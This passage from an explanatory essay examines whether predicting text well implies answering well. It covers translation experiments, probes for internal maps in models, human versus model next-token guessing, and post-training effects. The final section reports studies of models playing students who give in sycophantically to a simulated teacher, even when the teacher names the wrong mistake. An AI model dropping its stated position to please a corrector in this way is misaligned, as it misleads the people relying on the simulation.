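| Everything | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Without bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
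| Parallel documents put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Code-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

(The BLEU averages are the paper's own. Its scores for the six directions of translation actually average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8 in the last three rows, which doesn't change the pattern.)

Models trained without bilingual documents lost more than half of their translation score, and restoring the 0.3 percent of the text that was parallel recovered nearly all of that loss. Their scores on the questions hardly changed. XQuAD scores dropped slightly, which makes sense because the answers have to be in a different language from the passage and so involve a little translation. There was only one model for each mixture and language pair, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

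The models trained without bilingual documents failed at translation in two ways. When asked to translate from English into German, with five examples in the prompt, the model without them wrote German only 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent for the model trained on everything. Most of its other replies were in English. When it did write German, its translations were worse. The paper gives two sets of BLEU scores for these replies, 7.7 against 17.4 and 18.5 against 25.1. The translations usually kept the gist but lost details. For example, a man who was a hero to "his kids and his wife" became a hero to his "Familie" and his wife.

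So both explanations are partly right. The models could answer a German question about an English passage after learning from separate English and German texts, but they needed examples of translation to translate well. This doesn't necessarily apply to today's assistants, because Briakou and colleagues found that translations mattered much less to a model with 8 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a model as large as the ones people use. Shao and colleagues also tested only European languages that share an alphabet.

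Which explanation is right doesn't matter much for the old argument, because a model that learns from translations on web pages has still learned by predicting text. The results for models trained without bilingual documents don't contradict the argument either. If the training text contains no translations, it contains no dialogs in which someone asks for one and gets it, so even a perfect predictor of that text could give any reply to such a request. The more surprising result is that these models could translate as well as they did.

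The experiment also illustrates how little a model's average loss can reveal. Suppose half the tokens in the parallel documents are translations of the other half, so the translated tokens make up about 0.15 percent of all the text. If a model's loss is 2.5 nats higher on each of these tokens, as in the invented example above, its average loss is only 0.004 nats higher.

### Shared features

If a model represents a cat the same way in English and French, researchers should be able to find that representation in its activations. Shao and colleagues ran 3,000 pairs of translated sentences and 2,000 pairs of translated words through their models. For each sentence or word, they checked whether the most similar activations in the other language belonged to its translation.

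| Layer (of 24) | Sentences, everything | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, everything | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| Layer 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| Last layer | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Models trained without bilingual documents matched sentences almost as well, but were much worse at matching words. This fits their behavior, since a reader can answer a question about a passage from the general meaning of its sentences, but a translator needs the German word for "kids".

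Similar activations across languages don't prove that a model uses them, so Lindsey and colleagues changed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activity that each represent one idea. They had the model complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, while other features represented the language of the reply. When they replaced the features for an opposite with those for a synonym, the model gave a word for "small" instead of one for "large" in each language. When they changed the language features, it gave the right answer in a different language.

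This is better evidence that the model partly uses ideas that aren't specific to any one language. But the shared features were more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second language to a model's training changes how it represents English sentences, and that this change is larger than the typical difference between two English-only models. For most of the languages tested, this held even when the models had learned from different English documents.

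### Facts that stay in one language

XQuAD and MLQA put the passage containing the answer in the prompt, so they don't test whether a model can recall in English a fact it learned from French text. A model can fail to recall a fact even in the language where it learned it, and recall is harder still in another language.

In 2025 Omer Goldman and colleagues built a test called ECLeKTic from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. They wrote questions about these articles and translated them into the other eleven. All eight models they tested had trouble answering the translated questions, even when they could answer in the article's own language. Models also learn from text outside Wikipedia, so some of the facts were probably available in other languages too. The scores are therefore probably higher than they would be if the models had seen each fact in only one language.

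Jirui Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models knew more facts in most languages, but their answers were no more consistent from one language to another. The models they studied are old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

A model can share features across languages and still be unable to use a fact in every language, because a shared feature for "bridge" or "architect" doesn't connect a particular bridge to its architect. The model learned that connection from a few sentences, and it may depend on how those sentences wrote the bridge's name, which has entirely different characters in Hebrew and English.

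As with reversed questions, this is a failure of prediction, because a model that can name the architect only in Hebrew has a high loss on English dialogs that give the name. We would miss the failure if we measured the model's loss only on the original Hebrew article.

### Models against professional translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems on new texts every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in ten of those it matched or beat a professional human translator.

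These are some of the scores for translation from English:

| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.3 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 |

Different people judged each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The gap between the two models is much wider for Estonian and Icelandic, which have few speakers and little text, than for Russian or Ukrainian. But the amount of text isn't the only factor. Gemini did very well on Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with far less text online than Japanese. Bhojpuri's similarity to Hindi may have helped.

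The Maasai scores are almost useless for judging the models, because the judges also gave the human translator less than 10 points and hardly agreed with one another. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. Similarly, systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce standard written Arabic.

A program that learned from people's translations may be able to do better than a professional partly because each translator makes different mistakes. If one in 20 translators misreads a phrase, a perfect predictor gives that misreading a probability of 0.05, and greedy decoding leaves it out. But these systems had also been through post-training, and Gemini could generate reasoning before translating, so the results don't show how well a base model would do.

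The models did less well in the 2026 evaluation. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), one of the participating teams, analyzed its published scores in *In the Blind*. Human translations written from scratch came first overall. Machine translations that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on how the team averaged the scores. This ranking is approximate because the judges scored each system on a somewhat different set of texts, and human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs. The systems included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

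The six strongest systems did well on some languages with relatively little text. They averaged about 82 points for both Armenian and Kazakh, judging by the scores Kanojia and colleagues give for their own entry and the gap between it and those systems. There was no human translation into either language for comparison.

Weaker models may still switch to a better-known language. Kanojia and colleagues collected translations from seven models and used automatic quality scores to choose the best translation of each document. Of the 198 translations they chose for Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian. These figures aren't the error rate of any one model, because a fluent Russian translation could score highest even if it was the only one among the candidates. But they show that models can translate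 into a language with more text than the one requested, and that automatic scoring can rate those translations highest.

### Which languages does the model predict well?

Languages with little text on the web also have few translations for a model to learn from. Briakou and colleagues found that the number of passages with translations in each language was strongly correlated with the total number of passages in that language (0.94). Given five sample translations, their model with 8 billion parameters averaged 30.4 BLEU when translating into English from the four languages with the most text, but 6.6 from the 29 with the least.

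As with rare questions, a model can have a low average loss and still predict Maasai dialogs badly. If such a model writes bad Maasai, that isn't evidence against the claim that good prediction leads to good answers.

The argument therefore applies to only one language and one kind of dialog at a time. A low excess loss on dialogs where people translate English into Ukrainian implies good translations into Ukrainian, but it doesn't imply good translations into Maasai, or even from Ukrainian into English. A low loss on ordinary Ukrainian conversation isn't enough either, since the models trained without bilingual documents had learned a lot of German and still answered requests for German in English more than half the time.

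## Do correct answers about places show that a model has a map?

Naming Canberra as the capital of Australia takes one stored fact. Other questions depend on how places relate to one another, such as whether Canberra is closer to Hobart or Brisbane, or how to reach it when the highway is closed. Someone with a map can give consistent answers to all of these, while someone with a list of facts can answer only what is on the list, and its entries may contradict each other.

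Psychologists drew this distinction before language models existed. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world, and Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. A rat could find such a shortcut with a map, but not with only a memorized list of turns. Researchers call such an internal picture a world model, and they disagree about whether language models have one.

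A map is also much smaller than a list of distances. The coordinates of 39,585 places are 79,170 numbers, but those places form 783 million pairs, each with its own distance. Unlike the table of 10-digit sums, a table of these distances would fit into a model with 8 billion parameters. But the model couldn't learn the table from text, because most of the pairs never appear together. To predict answers about arbitrary pairs, it needs some way to combine what it has stored about each place. Ordinary dialogs may not contain enough questions about pairs of places for the model to learn this in training.

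### Latitude and longitude in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for coordinates inside Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through each model and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude as weighted sums of these activations, and tested it on places not used to train it. They did the same with places in the United States and in New York City.

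The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that predicts the average coordinates for every place scores 0.

| Places | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the activations only mark which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's coordinates during training and put every place in the middle of its country. They therefore left all the places in one country out of the training data and tested the probes on those places. The probes were much less accurate there, though still far better than chance. They usually got the country's direction right but not its exact position.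 Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much a probe could recover from simple word associations. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarizes which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on the average of the word vectors in each name, and on vectors that summarize the words and links around mentions of each place in Wikipedia.

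| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia vector for the place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Word associations contain this much geographic information because texts about places in the same region share vocabulary. For example, the vectors of eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western place names are closer to the names of American universities.

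Llama 2 did better, but mostly by putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in each country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama 2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. It rose to 0.55 when Barenholtz removed the information about countries from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, so the model has some information about where in a country a place lies. But half of the original probe's predictions were off by more than 758 km, about three times the 250 km or so between Canberra and Sydney.

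Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack maps. The Wikipedia vectors also had an advantage over Llama 2, which had to identify each place from its name alone.

### Does the model use the coordinates?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons that track location, and set them to zero while the smallest Llama 2 model read Wikipedia articles. Without one of these neurons, the model gave "Europe" about a seventh of its earlier probability (a 1.97-nat rise in loss) in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Without another neuron, most of the largest increases in loss were in descriptions of climate.

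So information about location helps a model predict ordinary text. But these are the passages where removing the neuron worsened predictions the most, and removing a neuron that only separates Europe or the tropics from everywhere else could have the same effect.

The evidence is also mixed for layouts that a model reads about in its prompt. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes could partly recover positions and directions from models' activations, with an R² of up to 0.40, and that changing the activations changed the answers. But the representations were short-lived, and the models used largely different features for different kinds of spatial task, whereas a map would serve for all of them. *SpatialText* (2026) tests models on scenes described only in words. The models relied on common arrangements when a question required keeping track of the actual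 layout.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model can answer some questions about places by combining stored facts, without a map. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their trace of the model's computation showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. This is evidence that the model didn't just recall a similar sentence it had memorized.

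They tested this by changing the middle step. They recorded the features for California while the model completed the same sentence about Oakland, then put them in place of the features for Texas in the sentence about Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for Dallas instead, it named other state capitals.

This is good evidence that the model took the two steps, although the trace also showed a shortcut operating alongside them. A memorized sentence about Dallas would not produce Sacramento. However, the model needed only two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Neither fact gives the distance or direction from Dallas to Austin.

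### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Testing whether a model has a map is easier when we know exactly what the map should contain. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used real taxi pickups and dropoffs in Manhattan to generate routes over a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text with the start, the destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". They then trained models from scratch to predict the next token in these routes, without ever giving them the map.

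One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the length of each street, and a third on random walks. All three did well on the usual tests. Their most probable next move was legal almost 100 percent of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were valid, and 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

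Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the predictions fitted together as they would if they came from one map:

- **Compression.** If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves should be possible from there on. The score falls when a model accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other.
- **Distinction.** If two routes lead to different intersections, or have different destinations, some continuations should be possible after one and not the other. The score is the share of these differences that the model reproduces.
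- **Detours.** During a ride, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's move with a random legal one, and checked whether it still completed a valid route.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next moves | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
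| Valid routes, 1% of moves replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced | 0% | 74% |

When 1 percent of moves were replaced, the first model completed 69 percent of its rides. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so at that rate about two thirds of rides would have no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). The closeness of the two figures suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

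Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes, adding a street wherever a route needed one. This map had flyovers above other streets, and streets labeled northwest that ran east. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

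The same paper proves that a model that always identifies exactly which next moves are legal will also get every longer route right. This agrees with the old argument about perfect predictors. But a nearly perfect predictor may have no map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of possible positions, because the columns are rarely full.

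### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026) looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90 percent of the time. A probe also used the activations to predict where a legal move would lead, and it was right for 89.2 percent of moves from intersections it hadn't trained on.

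The model also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the pattern of activity for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for one next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 tests, the model then produced the move that would reach the destination from the new position. With patterns for random intersections, it produced that move 8 percent of the time.

The model's impossible streets came from errors in tracking the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the pattern for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. This often happened when the taxi was far into a long ride and still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurs in the training routes. The map drawn from the routes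 included each of these mistakes as if the model represented a street there.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the pattern for the true position after every move. The share of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. On a harder version of the detour test, which forces the model to take its least likely legal moves, success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

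Some of the original failures may have come from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With 75 percent of moves replaced, an ordinary next-token predictor completed 85 percent of rides, compared with 74 percent in the original study. Also training the model to predict its own next internal state raised this to 95 percent. Teoh and colleagues argue that next-token prediction alone doesn't require a model to keep an up-to-date record of its position, because the earlier moves are always available to it.

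The models trained on shortest routes are better evidence that good prediction doesn't require a map. In the same tests, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position from these models for only 13 to 17 percent of intersections, and the models failed almost every detour ride. They did represent the direction of the destination, which is probably very useful for predicting a shortest route.

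The amount of training text doesn't explain the difference. The model trained on slightly altered shortest routes had 31 million of them, about ten times as many as the first model, but scored only 0.05 on compression. Random walks show many more of the ways to get from one place to another. Variety had a similar effect with the invented biographies, where models could answer questions about people only after reading varied descriptions of them.

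### Orbits without gravity

A model can also have a consistent picture that differs from the one researchers are looking for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to give the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to find a formula that fitted its answers.

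Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law.

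But predicting these orbits doesn't require Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described before Newton was born. A model that fits an ellipse to a planet's earlier positions can predict the later ones without calculating any force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that small models do this when they can see many earlier positions. They used a simpler simulation with one planet and gave the models coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. When the models could see 100 positions, probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the models could see only the last two positions, which are enough to work out how the planet is moving, probes could read the force almost perfectly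 (0.999) but the ellipse less well.

The model that fitted ellipses also predicted better, so in this case training for better predictions would favor Kepler's picture over Newton's. The two would give different predictions if another star passed close to the planet, but the training data contained no such event.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the model had no information about which tokens stood for neighboring positions. It learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

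### Which dialogs would expose the difference?

These results are compatible because many different internal pictures can lead to nearly the same predictions. For example, Vafa and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to reproduce the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal next moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one, because the errors were in squares that didn't affect them.

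If only one in 10,000 requests for directions involves a closed road, a model without a map can have almost the same average loss as a model with one. As with other rare questions, the difference is easy to measure only on a test made up of requests that involve closed roads.

A test for a map therefore needs questions that people rarely ask:

| Ordinary question | Less common question |
|---|---|
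| How far is Canberra from Sydney? | Is Canberra closer to Hobart or to Brisbane? |
| How do I drive from Sydney to Canberra? | I'm in Goulburn and the highway to Canberra is closed. Which way should I go? |
| Which direction is Perth from Adelaide? | I flew from Adelaide to Perth and then to Darwin. Which direction is Adelaide from here? |

Any one of these questions might appear in the training text, so a single correct answer is weak evidence of a map. A better test is to ask many related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, the straight-line distance the model gives from Canberra to Brisbane shouldn't be greater than the sum of those it gives from Canberra to Sydney and from Sydney to Brisbane. If two sets of directions end at the same corner, the model should also give the same advice about where to go next.

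In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues tried a check of this kind on language models, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true, so its compression score was only 0.21. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and this result may not hold for them.

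Good prediction would require something like a map if the dialogs contained enough questions of this kind. Manhattan's intersections form about 21 million pairs of start and destination. Combining each pair with the closure of any one of the 9,846 streets makes about 200 billion possible requests for directions. The random-walk data contains 91 million routes, too few for a model to learn each answer separately. A model with a low excess loss on a varied sample of these requests would need to work out new routes from what it had learned about the streets. But if people only ask which country a city is in, a model can predict their dialogs perfectly with a list of cities and their countries.

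## Can a system answer well without predicting dialogs well?

A system can answer questions well without predicting dialogs well if the questions are narrow enough. A pocket calculator, for example, adds 47 and 38 correctly but can't predict dialogs at all. The database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe would answer more questions and predict dialogs just as badly. It is less obvious whether a system that can discuss almost anything, such as a chat assistant, could also predict dialogs badly.

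A system needs only one acceptable reply to answer a question, but to predict dialogs exactly it needs the right probability for every reply that people might give. Suppose someone types "whats 47+38" to a friend late at night. The friend might write "85", "its 85 lol", "75" or "use a calculator". A perfect predictor has to match how often tired people forget to carry and how often annoyed ones refuse to help. It also has to match how often the asker then says thanks, makes a joke or sends another sum.

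A system can answer correctly but predict dialogs badly because people word the same answer in different ways. A machine that always replies "It is Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital is right, but it predicts people's replies very poorly. This is why Mahoney considered ideal compression harder than passing the Turing test.

### Hashes before their inputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a text that lists hashes, each followed by its input. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of characters. Computing a hash is quick, but with a good hash function, no known way to recover the input is much faster than trying inputs until one matches.

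Suppose the author picks a random string of eight lowercase letters, has a computer hash it, and writes the hash before the string. A model that reads from left to right must predict the string from the hash. If it can't reverse the hash, it can do no better than treat all 26⁸ possible strings (about 209 billion) as equally likely, which gives a loss of about 26 nats per string. All of this is excess loss, because the hash determines the string. Cao and Vempala's text that gives a product before its prime factors has the same structure.

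Yudkowsky also gave examples closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper contains findings that its authors had to run an experiment to get. A writer may spend days on a paragraph, while a model has only a fixed number of layers to predict each token. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make can take more understanding than that person has. He compared the predictor to an actress, who can act out someone's mistakes without being as error-prone herself.

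Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, though he didn't expect models to succeed at the hardest cases, such as factoring the product of two large primes. Some readers objected in the comments that being human has no fixed level of difficulty either, since a person can always get better at what people do. They added that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a real system will reach. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That claim is sound, and it means an assistant could answer every question people ask and still be far from predicting text perfectly.

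### People against small models

People answer questions well, so measuring how well they predict the next token is a good test of whether the two abilities go together. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a guessing game much like Shannon's, but with tokens instead of letters. Each player read through a random passage from a collection of web pages, guessing each token before seeing it.

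Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, got between 26 and 32 percent right. The players may have done worse partly because people aren't used to tokens, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

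A person's first guess doesn't show how likely they think the other tokens are, and nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token. So in a second game, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from the smallest version of GPT-2. They chose how likely each was to be the real one, on a scale from 1 to 99 percent.

Such comparisons are enough to work out a probability. Suppose a player thinks "Sydney" is half as likely as "Canberra", "the" is a quarter as likely as "Canberra", and nothing else is possible. The player's probability for "Canberra" is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.57. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the same sum for the whole vocabulary from a sample of likely tokens. By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters).

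The perplexity result is less reliable than the first result. Some players found the scoring confusing, and a few badly judged probabilities can raise perplexity a lot. But the method also tends to underestimate the perplexity of any predictor. The results of the two games still agree, and they contradict Gwern's 2020 estimate that people were well ahead of models.

The same small GPT-2 was very bad at answering questions, and did far worse than Radford on the factual questions described earlier. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a model has to learn anything that might help it predict the next token, including features that don't affect whether a text makes sense. A person writing, however, only has to come up with one reasonable continuation.

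A good average can therefore come from tokens that have nothing to do with answers. Here is an invented comparison on a 40-token dialog with one answer token:

| | Loss on the answer token | Average loss on the other 39 | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who knows the answer | 0.105 nats | 4.0 nats | 3.90 nats |
| Small model that doesn't | 4.6 nats | 3.3 nats | 3.33 nats |

The model predicts the dialog better, although it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01.

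### Better answers, worse predictions

Post-training makes models a little more like people in this respect, because it improves their answers but worsens their predictions of ordinary text. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, compared models before and after post-training on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. For Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, their scores imply a loss of 2.61 bits per token before post-training and about 3.20 after. Including instruction examples in pretraining had almost no effect on the loss, so the increase seems to come from post-training. The increase was larger in newer models, which go through more elaborate post-training.

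Loss also becomes a poor guide to ability after post-training. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between perplexity and accuracy among post-trained models. Yuan and colleagues note, however, that a base model's loss still helps forecast how well the finished assistant will perform.

A model can get worse at predicting ordinary text without getting worse at predicting dialogs. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than its base model's. Yet it predicted better in 17 of the 26 groups of words and contexts where the two clearly differed. The paper's post-trained models also generally did better on conversational phrases.

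More direct evidence comes from predicting what people do. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected written records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it didn't, and one participant pressed R for "seaplane". A system that answers well will choose E, but a good predictor of people has to assign some probability to R.

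In almost every comparison, the base model gave people's actual responses a higher probability than its post-trained version did. The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations for the different kinds of post-training. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. The post-trained models' most probable responses also matched people's less often, so greater certainty can't be the whole explanation for the gap. Greater certainty alone wouldn't change which response was most probable.

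Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found an exception using 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation. In comparisons between paired base and post-trained models, the base model predicted these decisions better in 213 cases and the post-trained model in 22. But the post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models for single-round games, and about twice as often for choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the multi-round games.

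Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions toward what people should do. This makes the predictions more accurate when people act roughly as theory recommends, but less accurate once they start to bluff or take revenge. If that is right, an assistant may be good at predicting simple question-and-answer dialogs, where the usual reply is the correct one, but bad at predicting long arguments.

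### Right more often, but badly calibrated

GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse in post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead tested answers that models wrote freely. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 named Paris, the model's confidence in that answer was 70 percent.

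Nearly all the base models, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many assistants were overconfident. Three versions of the same Mistral model help to show why. The base model and a version trained to predict sample responses were both fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences between responses was not. Unlike training for prediction, training on preferences does not reward calibration.

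Calibration can also get worse without post-training. When base models wrote out their working on school-level mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it came up in a much smaller share of the 50 attempts than that accuracy would justify. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to reach. It can't do this on a hard problem, which is why writing out the working is useful.

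Further training can repair some of this, but it may lower benchmark scores. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports training 12 models to be better calibrated. With one method, perplexity stayed the same or improved for 11 of them, but the overall benchmark score fell for most of the models.

### Playing the user

A dialog has two sides, and a predictor of dialogs has to predict the questions too. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a Llama 3 base model on the users' side of 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT. They then measured perplexity on what new users wrote, giving each model a short summary of what the user wanted:

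| Model (8 billion parameters) | Perplexity on users' messages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, base model | 48.1 |
| Llama 3, assistant | 21.4 |
| UserLM, trained to play the user | 4.3 |

The assistant predicted dialogs better than the base model here, so post-training doesn't make a model worse at predicting every kind of dialog. The base model may have done worse only because it was unfamiliar with the format of the chats. When Naous and colleagues trained user models, those that started from a base model still reached lower perplexity than those that started from an assistant.

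Assistants had trouble staying in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and its conversation partner said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A real user who needs help can't supply it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stronger assistant, avoided answering only 39 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94 percent for UserLM.

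The choice of simulated user also affects how well assistants score. GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent on mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but 57.4 percent when UserLM did. UserLM's requests were less direct and more like those of real users.

### Playing the student

Teachers and developers want models to imitate students, including their mistakes. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about what short programs do. One program checks whether a list has any items and whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check. A novice who believes Python always makes both checks will expect an error.

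Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered all 60 questions correctly. When told to answer like someone with a particular misconception, it gave the matching wrong answer 96.7 percent of the time. Qwen3-coder, a model specialized in programming, gave the correct answer anyway 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for a general Qwen3 model of the same size. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-coder started with the misconception and then switched to solving the problem.

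So a strong model can imitate a mistake when someone names it. Predicting a real student is harder, because the model has to work out which mistake the student will make and when the student will give it up. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested the second part. They had models play students who had already given a wrong answer, such as 82 − 25 = 63, which comes from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A simulated teacher then explained the actual mistake, explained a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, the models switched to the correct answer this often:

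| Model | Actual mistake explained | Different mistake explained | Told only that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 94% | 93% | 92% |

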